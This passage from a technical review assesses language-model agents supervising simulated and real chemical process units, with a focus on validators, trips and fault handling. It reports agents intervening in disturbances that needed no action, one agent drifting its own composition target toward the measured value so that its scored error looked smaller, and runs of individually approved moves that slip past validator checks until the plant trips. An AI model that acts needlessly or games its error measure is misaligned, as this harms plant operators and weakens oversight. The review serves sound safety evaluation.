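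The effective sample is also smaller than 39, because the three runs of each scenario differ only in noise. If the 13 scenarios were independent draws from the disturbances a plant might meet, zero trips would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 21%.

Sonnet-5 at high effort used all 12 decisions allowed in each of its 39 runs, 468 in total. With a check at least every two hours, 12 decisions last at most 24 hours, so the plant ran on the model's last settings for the second half of each run. That is a good sign for the settings, but the study tested at most a day of continuous supervision.

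### Production and product quality

The count of surviving runs does not measure how much the plant produced. In one safety-gap scenario, an imbalance between the reactants caused a pressure trip after about six hours under reduced control. The model switched on the composition trims, cut production and then adjusted the reactor level, and the plant ran for the full 48 hours. The model also reduced the reactant feed further than full control did.

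Alhazmi reports that the model generally gave up more production than necessary. Its instructions ranked safety first and economics last, and did not include restoring production once the danger had passed. The suggested remedy is to add such an instruction. This change would need its own test, because raising production again also disturbs the plant.

The count also ignores product quality. In one quality-gap scenario, the product was supposed to change from 54% to 40% G, but Sonnet-5 took no action in any of the three runs. The product settled 13.6 percentage points from its target, yet all three runs counted as successes because the plant had not tripped. The summary did not include the gap between the target and actual grade. When Alhazmi added it, the model switched on the trims every time and the error fell to 0.2 points. Across all nine quality-gap runs, the average error fell from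 4.8 to 0.3 points, which matched full control.

The model had missed the problem because its input lacked a calculated number, and a larger model might well have missed it too. But more information does not always help. Vyas and Mercangöz gave extra process descriptions and an operating manual to agents that had failed on another simulated plant, and found no consistent improvement. In several trials the agents kept requesting more reflux while the drum that supplied it was running empty, although their input included the drum's level.

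### Diagnosis

The language models had a clearer advantage over the script in naming the cause of a disturbance. Naming the cause could matter even when both choose the same action, since a maintenance crew needs to know what to repair.

The scoring was generous. The model picked one of 12 diagnoses at each decision, and a run counted as correct if any of its picks matched one of the one or two labels assigned to the scenario. An agent guessing at random 12 times would be right at least once with probability

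1 − (11/12)¹² = 65%

if one label was correct, and 89% if two were. The models were not guessing at random, but an operator has to act on the current diagnosis, without knowing which of the 12 will turn out to be right.

Accuracy was consistently lower when Alhazmi scored only the final diagnosis, because in some runs the model found the cause and then changed its diagnosis. Some of those changes may be reasonable, since a plant that has recovered can look as if nothing is wrong, but at least one was not, and that run ended in a trip.

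### Needless intervention

The four model configurations completed 60 runs in total on the five scenarios that required no action, and the models intervened in 40 of them (42 in an earlier version of the paper). The plant kept running after nearly all these interventions, but one caused a trip that would not otherwise have happened.

The models' instructions called for restraint when a disturbance would correct itself, and their summary included a forecast of what would happen if they did nothing. They still intervened in two-thirds of the runs, which is a strong argument for enforcing restraint in software.

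An agent that reacts to everything can handle every dangerous disturbance correctly and still wear out valves, lose production and interrupt operators on ordinary days, which are far more common. This fault shows up in a count of needless interventions but not in a count of trips. With one trip in 60 runs, the trip rate could be anywhere from 0.04% to 9%. That range is too wide to predict how often a real plant would stop, but a rate near the upper end would be intolerable on a unit that has a self-correcting disturbance every week.

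The measure has two weaknesses. It gives a tiny setpoint change the same weight as a 50% production cut, so it should be reported with the size of the moves and the production lost. It also depends on knowing what would have happened without the agent. A simulator can replay the same disturbance with the agent switched off, but on a real plant nobody can be sure afterwards that an intervention was unnecessary.

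### The three trips

Sonnet-5 at low effort caused one of the three trips in the 156 model runs. A reactant imbalance arose while the plant was running at elevated production, and the model misdiagnosed it as a sticking valve. Its moves overfilled the stripper, which reached its high-level interlock after 11.6 hours. At high effort, with the same scenario and noise, the model identified the imbalance, switched on the trims, cut production in stages and kept the plant running. The extra reasoning may explain the difference, but so may chance, because model outputs vary from one attempt to the next and Alhazmi did not repeat the runs.

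GLM-5.2 caused the other two. In one, the feed composition was varying randomly and no intervention was needed. The reactor pressure was normal and nothing was approaching a limit when the model diagnosed several simultaneous faults. It switched on the overrides, cut production, switched on the trims and moved setpoints. The stripper drained to its low-level interlock after 16.5 hours.

In its other trip, GLM-5.2 first recognised a composition upset and correctly switched on the trims. It then changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed, which had not occurred, and the setpoint changes it made in response overfilled the stripper.

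All three runs ended when the stripper level reached a limit, although the benchmark's dangerous disturbances were chosen because they raise the reactor pressure. The agents prevented the expected pressure failure but caused another in the stripper level, for which the forward simulation check had no minimum margin.

### How acceptable moves empty a vessel

A simplified example with invented flows shows how such a trip can get past the checks. The stripper holds 4.5 m³ and trips below 1 m³. The agent's first move leaves it draining at 0.2 m³ an hour. After six hours it would still hold 3.3 m³, so the move passes the checks.

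After four hours the stripper holds 3.7 m³, and a second move doubles the drain rate to 0.4 m³ an hour. The forecast is now 1.3 m³, still above the trip point, so the validator accepts this move too. Two hours later 2.9 m³ remains, and the stripper will trip in 4.75 hours even with no further action. A third move increases the drain rate slightly, which brings the trip forward by less than six minutes, and the validator accepts it. The plant stops just under 11 hours after the first move.

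Part of the problem is that the validator compares each move with "doing nothing", which means keeping all the agent's earlier changes. Each mistake therefore becomes part of the standard for judging the next move. In the example, the validator would have rejected the second move if it had used a 12-hour forecast or a rule that kept 1 m³ in reserve. However, longer forecasts depend more on the accuracy of the model, and a reserve takes away some of the buffer that the vessel exists to provide. A control-invariant set would solve the problem properly, but computing one for a plant with 50 states is very hard.

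Vyas and Mercangöz saw the same kind of failure on a simulated reactor and distillation column. When a hydrogen vent gradually lost capacity, an agent without a validator repeatedly cut the feed and changed the pressure setpoint. Without an agent, the plant would have tripped at about 178 minutes. It ran past that point and the fault ended, but the plant still stopped at 237 minutes because the agent's changes had emptied the reflux drum. In another run, the drum was leaking and the agent lowered its level setpoint, which made the controller withdraw even more liquid. The plant stopped after 23 minutes, when it would have run for 46 if the agent had done nothing.

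### Two statements about the validator

Alhazmi's paper seems to contradict itself about these trips. It states that all three occurred with no validator rejections, but it also reports two vetoes in a run of scenario S3, a milder reactant imbalance, that ended in a trip. Only three validated runs tripped. One was at elevated production and another was in a scenario that needed no action, so the S3 run must be the one in which GLM-5.2 abandoned its diagnosis.

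The earlier version of the paper makes the more careful claim that no failure involved an action the validator had rejected. That could be true even with two vetoes, since the validator could have blocked two proposals and approved others that caused the failures. It is also true of any working validator, because a rejected action never reaches the plant. Most likely, "no rejected action contributed" became "no rejections" in revision, though only the run's log could confirm this.

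The main finding holds either way, because the validator approved every move that led to the trips. If the vetoes did occur, the validator rejected the agent's proposals twice and then assessed each new one without taking those rejections into account. A plant could treat repeated vetoes as a reason to suspend the agent and call the operator.

### Removing the validator

Alhazmi also repeated the primary model's 39 runs without the forward simulation check, and again with no validator at all. The plant kept running in every case. The earlier version of the paper concludes from this that the model succeeded through its own decisions, not because a validator rejected bad proposals until a good one appeared.

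That conclusion is fair for Sonnet-5 at high effort on these 13 scenarios, but it is little evidence about the value of the validator. According to the earlier version, the simulation check never rejected any of this model's proposals, and the static checks rejected only three, all at or just beyond a limit. Removing a check that had never rejected a proposal was bound to change very little. Testing GLM-5.2 without the static checks would have been much more informative, because they had rejected 27 of its proposals and it had tripped twice.

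The runs "without a validator" kept other protections. The agent still could not move a valve directly, and it could test its ideas on the simulator before proposing them.

Vyas and Mercangöz found a larger effect. Their simulated plant makes acetone from isopropanol, and its 20 scenarios include failed pumps, a leak and a loss of cooling. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. They compared five arrangements: no validator beyond a check that the command could be executed; a second call to the language model as a judge; a forward simulation; rule checks on evidence, authority and procedure; and the rule checks combined with a simulation. They tested GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, on two schedules. In the first, it could act every five minutes while a fault persisted. In the second, it acted once per fault, and again only after a new top-priority alarm or pump failure. They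 tested Llama 3.2 3B, an even weaker model, only on the second schedule.

| Validator | Stops: GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | Stops: GPT-5 nano, few decisions | Stops: Llama 3.2 3B, few decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| Language-model judge | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| Forward simulation | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Rule checks | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Rule checks and simulation | 6 | 7 | 9 |

When the agent made repeated decisions, a simulation or rule checks prevented four of the nine stops. When it made few decisions, most of that benefit disappeared for GPT-5 nano. An agent that acts less often has fewer chances to compound a mistake, but the two schedules also used different methods of diagnosis and feedback, so the number of decisions may not fully explain the difference. The language-model judge was the least dependable option, as it approved some proposals that led to trips and blocked others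 that might have kept the plant running.

Each combination ran only once, so differences of one or two stops mean little. Llama's improvement from 13 stops to 7 is less likely to be chance, but rejecting bad actions may not explain it. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, Llama did nothing without a validator but started the spare within 2.5 minutes with the rule checks. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the form the model had to fill in for the rule checks may have guided it to a usable command.

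### Proposed safeguards

Alhazmi concludes from the failures that agents must be kept from intervening when a disturbance will correct itself, that their diagnoses must persist, and that the linked vessel levels must be monitored over many moves.

A simple rule would block every change while the six-hour forecast stays within the limits. This would probably have prevented GLM-5.2's needless trip. It would also have stopped Sonnet-5 from correcting the product grade, because the grade error threatened no limit, so the rule must also allow changes needed to meet production targets. If a slow disturbance took ten hours to become dangerous, the forecast would not show the danger for the first four.

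Persistence would require the agent to give new evidence before dropping a diagnosis. That would address GLM-5.2's change of diagnosis, but it could have made Sonnet-5's low-effort run worse by holding the model to its diagnosis of a sticking valve. Perhaps the agent should have to show that its diagnosis still predicts what the plant is doing, and hand over to the operator when it does not.

Monitoring over many moves is the most important of the three, because every trip developed over many moves. The validator could keep a second forecast based on the settings from before the agent's first change. If that forecast stays within limits but the plant is now heading for one, the agent is the probable cause, and the validator can restore the old settings before the plant reaches the limit. The forecast would have to include any disturbances since the first change, or the validator would attribute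 their effects to the agent.

### Perfect forecasts on one simulated plant

According to the current version of the paper, from December 2026, every forecast started from the exact values of all 50 of the plant's state variables and included the disturbance then under way. No real plant has this information. Alhazmi presents the arrangement as an upper bound, so any remaining failure must come from the agent's decisions or from checking one action at a time. On that reading, the three trips are more serious than they first appear, because they happened even with perfect foresight.

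The earlier version instead describes an ordinary process model that started from an estimate of the plant's state and had no information about the disturbance. According to that version, this missing information explains why some moves that later contributed to trips were approved. The two descriptions lead to different remedies, since better forecasts would help in only one case. Anyone building on the result would first need to know which simulator produced the published runs.

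Under either description, the same simulator produced the forecast in the summary, ran the model's queries and performed the validator's check. An error in the simulator would bias the agent and the validator in the same direction. The benchmark could not reveal such an error under the December description, because the simulator and the plant were identical in that description.

The tests also included no sensor or actuator faults, although both were on the list of possible diagnoses. Every accepted action took effect after three simulated minutes, however long the model took to answer. Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while their agents decided, and GPT-5 nano with the forward simulation needed about two minutes for each decision. That delay would matter on a plant where a failed reflux pump causes a stop within seven minutes. Every dangerous scenario in Alhazmi's benchmark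 also had a ready-made solution, so the benchmark did not test how an agent copes when no existing control loop or procedure will work.

The study did not include human operators either, so a score of 39 out of 39 does not show that an agent is as good as a trained person. That comparison could be made on the same plant, since Ung (2025) built an open simulator based on the Tennessee Eastman process to study how people handle floods of alarms. A fair trial would give the operators and the agent the same information and keep the plant running while they decide what to do.

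## Simulated and laboratory tests on single units

Tests on a single unit let researchers compare an agent directly with the PID and MPC controllers it would join or replace. Christian Rosenthal made this comparison on a simulated distillation column in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*. The language model helped when the column had to reach a new operating condition but did harm when the column only had to hold its current one.

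### Four ways to run one column

The column is Skogestad's "Column A", a standard test model with 40 stages and 82 state variables. It splits an equal mixture of two components into a top product containing 99% light component and a bottom product containing 1%. Two control loops hold the liquid levels, which leaves the reflux and the boilup to control the two product compositions.

Reflux and boilup interfere with each other. Engineers measure this with the relative gain, which is an input's effect on the product it controls when the other loop is off, divided by its effect when the other loop is holding the other product steady. A value of 1 means no interference. On Column A the value is about 36, so reflux has only about a thirty-sixth of its usual effect on the top product when boilup is holding the bottom product steady.

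Rosenthal ran the column in four ways, with the same level control and the same disturbances:

- **PID:** two loops hold the compositions at fixed targets.
- **Linear MPC:** one controller handles both compositions together, also with fixed targets.
- **Agent:** a language model proposes new composition targets every five minutes, and the linear MPC carries them out.
- **Agent with validator:** a simulation checks each of the agent's proposals before the MPC receives it.

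The main model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. At each decision, it received the compositions, flows, feed conditions and accumulated error, and returned two targets with a reason. Simple rules rejected impossible targets, such as a bottom product richer in the light component than the top product. The model could revise a rejected answer up to twice.

The validator copied the column's current state and ran the copy for 30 minutes with the proposed targets and the present feed. It then checked the predicted path against nine constraints, which covered the purity of both products, the liquid held in the condenser and reboiler, physically possible flows and compositions, and the range of the actuators. If the path broke any constraint, the validator kept the last target it had accepted.

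### Reaching a target and holding it

Rosenthal scored each run by its integrated absolute error, the gap between a product's composition and its specification, added up over time:

IAE = ∫ |y(t) − y_spec| dt

A top product at 98% instead of 99% for 60 minutes scores 0.01 × 60 = 0.6. An error ten times as large that lasts six minutes also scores 0.6, so a reader cannot tell from the score alone whether a deviation was long and slight or short and severe.

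The main comparison used 16 combinations of feed rate and feed composition, all different from normal operating conditions. In the target acquisition task, the column started with flows suited to normal operation and had to reach the specification under the new conditions. In the disturbance rejection task, it started on specification and had to stay there when the feed changed. Rosenthal compared the 95th percentile of the error, which reflects bad runs more than typical ones.

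In target acquisition, the agent's error was 0.351 times that of model predictive control (MPC) alone, with an upper confidence bound of 0.361. In disturbance rejection, it was 10.18 times that of MPC alone, with an upper bound of 16.03. The bounds allow for chance differences between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain either result.

The agent's error was about 58, against 162 for MPC, but its win is less impressive than that ratio suggests. Even if those scores cover all five one-hour scenarios, an error of 58 means the two compositions were off by a combined 0.2 on average, so neither controller was making saleable product in its bad runs. About 416 of the agent's 800 target-acquisition runs failed to finish, and unfinished runs presumably have no error score. Rosenthal discounts a similar ratio from a second model, Nemotron-3-Super, because only 33 of its 800 runs finished. The same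 caution applies, less strongly, to the main result.

Linear MPC was also a weak baseline for this task. It approximates the column's behaviour around one operating point, and Rosenthal found no single tuning that worked both near normal conditions and far from them. A nonlinear MPC, or one that switches models as the feed changes, might remove the agent's advantage, but the comparison included neither.

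Rosenthal also tested disturbances at the normal feed condition. In one arrangement, the agent set targets for the PID loops. The agent's scores below are medians of ten runs.

| Change in the feed | PID alone | MPC alone | Agent with MPC | Agent with PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow up 20% | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.133 | 1.020 |
| Flow down 20% | 0.304 | 0.021 | 0.198 | 0.549 |
| Light component up 10% | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.139 |
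| Light component down 10% | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.147 |

Adding the agent to the PID loops multiplied the error by roughly two to eight. A plant that cannot afford MPC would therefore gain nothing here by using a language model instead. The agent's one apparent advantage over MPC, when the feed became richer, probably comes from the tuning of the MPC beneath it, because the agent seems to have proposed only the original specification in that scenario.

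### An agent that followed the disturbance

Much of the agent's trouble with disturbances came from an instruction to minimise the integrated absolute error without stating that the error was relative to a fixed specification. When the feed rose by 20% at one of the high-flow conditions, the bottom product became less pure, and in six of ten runs the agent moved its target toward the measured composition, which reduced the apparent error. The MPC then followed the worse target, and in one example Rosenthal describes, the light component in the bottom product reached 69% instead of 1%.

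Rosenthal added one clarifying instruction and repeated the ten runs. None of them drifted, and the median error fell from 6.40 to 0.126. The drift also disappeared at another operating point, where five of ten runs had drifted before. The headline ratio of 10.18 still comes from runs with the original instructions, because Rosenthal had committed in advance not to change the instructions after seeing results.

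The factor of ten therefore comes from one model with one flawed prompt. Nemotron-3-Super, with the original prompt, had an error about 1.7 to 2.0 times that of MPC. A language model probably adds error when linear MPC already performs adequately, but nobody has measured how much of that added error would remain across all 16 conditions with the corrected prompt.

The validator reduced the drift but did not eliminate it. At the worst operating point, it cut the 95th percentile of the error from 11.46 to 0.77. But it accepted the first few shifts in the target because each looked acceptable over the next 30 minutes. By the time it blocked one, the last accepted target was already off specification, and the validator held the column there. None of the runs Rosenthal checked had returned to within 0.001 of the specification by the end of the hour. The same weakness let individually acceptable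 moves add up to trips on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant.

The test's rules allowed absurd targets as long as they were physically possible. A simple clamp that kept the agent's bottom target between, say, 0.5% and 2% would probably have worked better. It would have stopped the drift almost at once, without any simulation.

### When the specification is also a limit

In a further 200 runs with the validator, Rosenthal recorded 590 blocked proposals. Of these, 534 broke the same constraint, an upper limit of 99% on the purity of the top product. The specification was also 99%, so there was no margin between the target and the limit.

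After several feed changes, the MPC settled with the top product 0.004 to 0.063 percentage points too pure. The validator had a tolerance of only 0.0001 points, so it predicted a violation whatever the agent proposed, even the specification itself. In three of the five scenarios at the normal feed condition, the validator blocked 11 of the 12 decisions in every run.

Rosenthal also counts 318 blocks that corrected harmful proposals, which at first seems incompatible with 534 blocks caused by a badly placed limit. The two figures sort the same 590 blocks in different ways. The 534 is a count by constraint, while the 318 comes from a count by effect:

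| Effect of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced an off-specification target with an accepted one, usually the specification | 318 |
| Replaced the specification with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run, because no earlier target existed to fall back on | 51 |

The counts overlap heavily. Only 56 blocks involved any other constraint, and one of those ended a run, so at least 263 of the 318 corrections came from the purity limit. In those cases the validator would have blocked a good target too, and the correction was right only because the fallback happened to be the correct target.

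This also explains why the validator improved performance at the normal feed condition. When the feed flow fell by 20%, the median error was 0.061 with the validator and 0.198 without it. After the first decision, the column ran on the original specification for the rest of the hour, so the validator had in effect disabled the agent.

The same geometry made a low feed rate unusable, although the agent had not drifted there in any of ten runs. The specification failed the check before the disturbance began, so all 50 runs at that feed rate ended at the first decision.

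Calling 99% purity a safety limit is questionable. A top product at 99.05% wastes a little energy but endangers nobody, and the nine constraints include no limit on pressure or flooding. A high count of interventions can therefore be a poor measure of how much danger a validator has averted. The reported interception rate of 100% is an even poorer measure, as Rosenthal acknowledges, because the validator's own forecast determines which proposals count as unsafe.

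Real columns will often have this problem, because the cheapest way to run one puts the more valuable product exactly at its purity limit. Rosenthal suggests moving the specification inside the limit by slightly more than the usual overshoot, but did not test this. On Column A, a gap of 0.1 percentage points would cover the measured offsets. On a real column, that gap could cost money on every tonne. It may be better to treat purity as a quality limit with some tolerance and reserve outright blocking for limits that protect people and equipment.

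### Two heaters on a laboratory bench

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, gave language models more direct control of real hardware. Their rig has two small electric heaters, with a fan blowing on one of them to imitate a fault. The model had to keep the average temperature at a setpoint without an underlying PID loop, by choosing the power of each heater, between 0 and 0.3 watts, for the next 30 seconds.

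One check tested whether each proposal would bring the average temperature closer to the setpoint, and another tested whether it stayed within the power limits. If a proposal failed, the model received another prompt describing the problem. The researchers also built a digital twin, a simulation of the same heaters, and paused it while the model generated its response.

| Controller | Average error on the rig | Average error on the digital twin |
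|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 °C | 0.21 °C |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 °C | 0.62 °C |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 0.82 °C |
| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | 1.29 °C |
| Two small Llama models | not tested | 1.88 and 2.12 °C |

GPT-3.5's error was about a third larger than PID's on the rig and three times as large on the twin. Vyas and Mercangöz describe the performance as similar to PID, which is reasonable for the rig but not for the twin. Differences in starting conditions and room temperature probably hid part of the gap on the rig.

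The models made basic physics mistakes in their reasoning. One answer gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter, and another ignored heat loss. In one comparison, the correct temperature rise between the 3rd and the 30th second was 0.53 °C, but the model predicted 3.74 °C. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are several generations old, and newer models should make fewer such errors. Still, a simulator can do this calculation exactly and much faster, so there is little reason to use a language model for it.

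The most useful result is that GPT-3.5 took longer to decide on the rig than on the twin, averaging 34 seconds instead of 12, with a longest wait of 73 seconds. While the model computed its next command, the real heaters kept running on the previous one, so the measured temperatures differed from the model's predictions. This led to more retries and longer waits. Each decision was meant to last 30 seconds, so the model was usually late.

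### Faults in a mixing unit and a reactor

Later experiments gave the models a supervisory job. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the model had to notice a clogged pipe in a simulated mixing unit and raise the pump's power. GPT-4o made all 15 expected actions, with one retry, when it had a plain-text description of the unit. When it had the unit's simulation code instead, it made 12 of 15 with six retries, which is some evidence for describing the unit in ordinary language.

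In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) extended the work to eight faults on two simulated units, a mixing unit and a stirred-tank reactor. In the mixing unit, three tanks empty into a fourth through a main pump or a bypass pump. One agent chose the next operating state, and another chose which pumps and valves to switch on. Three PID loops control the reactor's temperature, liquid level and inlet flow, and the agent could change their setpoints. Both agents used a graph of the plant's equipment and states, and monitoring software identified the fault for them.

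| Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit: pump failure | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: weak pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: clogged pipe | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: leak | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surface | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: weak pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
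| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Vyas and colleagues report totals of 60 out of 60 and 51 out of 60 for the mixing unit. Each total includes ten successful runs that their results do not itemise, probably the trials without a fault. Counting only the listed faults, the scores are 50 out of 50 and 41 out of 50. In their discussion, they also say that GPT-4.1-mini was completely successful in every scenario, but it succeeded in 28 of 30 runs on the reactor.

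On the reactor, a fixed fallback policy took over if the model had not produced an acceptable setpoint after five retries. The researchers counted such a run as a failure even if the reactor kept running. This is stricter and more informative than counting only shutdowns as failures, because the model gets no credit when the fallback policy keeps the reactor running.

GPT-4o-mini failed in different ways on the two hardest mixing-unit faults. When the main pump was weak, the model correctly chose the bypass route but then often switched on the main pump as well. When the sensor was faulty, it sometimes chose the bypass although the main route still worked. All its errors were unnecessary actions, and it never omitted a required pump or valve.

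The mixing unit test is weak evidence that a plant needs a language model. Four of its faults call for the bypass route and the fifth does not, so a five-row rule table would have scored 50 out of 50. The reactor test is better evidence because the agent had to balance production against temperature, but the study did not compare the agent with a rule table or MPC there. Ten runs per fault is also a small sample, because ten successes out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 26%.

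### When a symbolic check is enough

A symbolic check compares a proposal with stored facts about the plant. It can confirm that the equipment exists, that the next operating state can be reached from the current one, and that the chosen pumps and valves match that state. Unlike a forward simulation check, it does not predict what the process will do next.

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) recommends a symbolic check for a choice among fixed operating states, as on the mixing unit, and simulation for a change of setpoint. The symbolic check is enough if engineers have already established that every permitted state and transition is safe, because it then only has to confirm that the proposal is one of them.

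A reactor needs the simulation because symbolic checks can pass an action that will not work. In an invented example, a reaction releases 40 kilowatts for each unit of feed, the feed rate is 10 units, and fouling has reduced the maximum cooling to 300 kilowatts. The reaction is producing 400 kilowatts, so the temperature is rising even with the cooling valve fully open. The agent proposes lowering the temperature setpoint by 5 °C. The proposal passes every symbolic check because the setpoint exists, the new value is in range and the step is small. But the change would have no effect, because the valve cannot open any further, and a simulation would show the temperature still rising. If the agent instead cuts the feed to 7 units, the heat falls to 280 kilowatts, which the cooling can remove.

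Many upsets need both kinds of check, because the agent may first have to change the operating state and then find setpoints for the new state. The tutorial recommends checking the two stages separately, so that the agent does not mistake a bad setpoint for a bad choice of state. For a slow change such as a long temperature ramp, software should also keep comparing the actual path with the predicted one after the action starts.

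In *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) give each control loop its own language-model agent and use fixed MIN and MAX selectors to decide which agent's output reaches the equipment. The method uses no forecast or process model. They applied it to the ventilation of a dairy barn over four days, with a small language model that ran offline and made a decision every five minutes. The selectors settle conflicts between limits in the same way every time, whatever the agents output. But a selector can only choose among the values it receives, so a bad value from the agent with priority would still reach the equipment.

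### Retries and decision time

The time available for retries depends on how fast the process is moving. If T is the time until the process reaches a limit, and the fallback needs t_f to make it safe, the agent can make at most

n = (T − t_f) / (t_m + t_c)

attempts, where t_m is the model's response time and t_c the time for the check. Suppose a reactor will reach its limit in five minutes and the fallback needs two. A model that answers in 3 seconds can make 60 attempts with an almost instant symbolic check, but only 10 if each simulation takes 15 seconds. At the 34 seconds per decision seen on the heater rig, five remain.

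In the 2026 experiments, a single model call took 2 to 4 seconds, but a whole run averaged 33 to 41 seconds on the mixing unit and 43 to 52 seconds on the reactor. Most of the difference came from searching the plant graph, running simulations and retrying, so a faster model alone would not make such an agent fast.

Retries help only if the model uses each rejection to improve its next attempt. GPT-4.1-mini did this when the reactor's cooling valve was stuck, and found acceptable setpoints in all ten runs after about two retries on average. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on its first attempt in four runs and failed all five retries in the other six. If each attempt had independently had a 40% chance of success, the odds of that many failed retries would be about one in 4.5 million, so the model was evidently repeating the same mistake.

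Vyas and Mercangöz saw this directly in another test, where models had to find a route through randomly generated diagrams of operating states. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found one within five retries. A small Llama model found one in only 30% of the largest diagrams, and its retries mostly repeated routes that it had been told to avoid. (An ordinary search algorithm solves this task exactly, so it tests how well a model follows instructions, not whether a plant needs one.)

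The tutorial therefore suggests limiting how often the same type of failure may recur, instead of simply counting attempts. It also recommends feedback that names the limit, the size of the violation and the actuator involved. An agent that has twice asked for more cooling from a fully open valve is unlikely to do better on the fifth try, and the extra tries use up time that the fallback could use.

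In the 2025 mixing-unit test, Gill and colleagues describe a safety system that takes over when the retries run out, but their test program instead sent the rejected action to the simulated plant. Doing this on a real unit would defeat the purpose of the validator. Rosenthal's fallback to the last accepted target is safer, but it fails if the accepted targets have already drifted.

### What simulation and small rigs can show

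In simulation, researchers can repeat the same fault hundreds of times and let an agent fail without hurting anyone. Rosenthal needed the repeated runs to find a drift that affected only some of them and to trace it to a single missing instruction. But the validator in Rosenthal's study forecast the column's behaviour with an exact copy of the simulated column. Vyas and colleagues likewise assume a representative model, and they note that their simulation can check actions only against faults that someone has already modelled.

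A small rig exposes problems that a simulation can hide. The main one is that the process keeps changing while the model computes its response. The heater tests suggest that a practical remedy is to start each forecast from the state the unit will be in when the action takes effect, rather than its state when the model began computing. Rigs also add variation that nobody programmed. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) describes a small greenhouse in which a growing plant gradually changes the conditions that the heater and fans have to control.

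Such rigs differ greatly from a chemical plant. Two heaters of less than a watt cannot run away, flood or overfill, and the mixing unit and reactor in the 2026 tests were simulated. The mixing unit was modelled on a real one in a Hamburg laboratory, so testing on that hardware would be an obvious next step.

Changes in the language model can also invalidate a test result. Rosenthal asked the hosting company to turn off DeepSeek's step-by-step reasoning, but the responses contained it anyway. GLM-5.2, which ran all of Alhazmi's plant-wide scenarios, completed none of Rosenthal's ten trial runs because it could not keep to the required protocol. The tutorial recommends fixing the model version and replaying a set of recorded faults after every update. Replaying the faults would also be sensible after a change of hosting company or prompt.

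### When an agent should change the target

Rosenthal's agent made disturbances worse, while GPT-4.1-mini handled 78 of 80 faults in the tests by Vyas and colleagues, largely because the two situations required different responses. On Column A, the MPC could still meet the specification after the feed changed, so the best decision was to leave the targets alone. On the reactor with the stuck cooling valve, no controller could hold the old setpoints, so the setpoints had to change.

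The agents also differed in how often they could interfere. Rosenthal's agent made a decision every five minutes whether or not anything was wrong, whereas the reactor agent usually acted once, after other software had detected and identified a fault. Alhazmi's agents often intervened in disturbances that would have corrected themselves. Together, these results suggest that a language model is more useful when something else determines that the current targets can no longer be met.

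Rosenthal proposes a design along these lines, in which MPC would run the column by default and the language model would set targets only when the column had moved too far from the conditions for which the MPC's model was valid. A validator would still check every proposal. Pershing, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Human-in-the-Loop MPC*, take a more cautious approach on the same kind of heater rig. MPC controls the rig, a person stays in the loop, and the language model helps operators who are not MPC experts.

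Rosenthal has not tested the combined design, and its success would depend heavily on the rule for calling in the language model. Calling it in too readily would let the agent again disturb a column that MPC could have handled, while calling it in too late would leave the agent with a column already far off specification, the situation in which about half of its runs failed to finish.

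## Results from operating plants

Since 2022, a reinforcement-learning agent has operated two valves on a butadiene column at the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a task that no automatic controller was doing before. It is probably the most fully documented public example of an AI agent in closed-loop control of a chemical process unit. Plants began using language-model products later, and most of these are still used only for advice.

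### Two valves and a liquid level

The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. Waste heat supplies part of the energy and steam the rest. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026). Rain or snow could also disturb the column by suddenly changing the air temperature. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant's staff recall trying and failing to automate the valves with the DCS and with advanced control.

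Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told Control Global that the company did not want to replace controllers that already worked well. It looked for a process that needed frequent operator action, had useful data, and offered a real gain in stability, quality or energy use. This was a sensible way to choose, but it means the result may not apply to processes that are already well controlled. On Rosenthal's simulated column, where MPC already held the specification, adding an agent made disturbances worse.

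Yokogawa, which makes control systems, proposed the test in 2020, when the plant belonged to the chemical company JSR. Japan's industry ministry subsidised the project.

### How FKDPP learns

The agent uses an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). According to Yokogawa (2022), the company developed it with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018, then tested it on a three-tank water rig in 2019 and later on a simulation of an entire vinyl acetate plant.

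FKDPP learns from rewards, as the Q-learning agent on VTT's water tank did. Dynamic policy programming stores a preference P(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(η·P(s,a)). In its standard form, each round of learning updates the preference:

P(s,a) ← P(s,a) − M(s) + r + γ·M(s′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and M is the average preference in a state, weighted by the agent's probability of choosing each action. The factor γ sets the weight of later rewards, as in Q-learning. An action gains preference if it turns out better than the average for its state and loses preference if it turns out worse.

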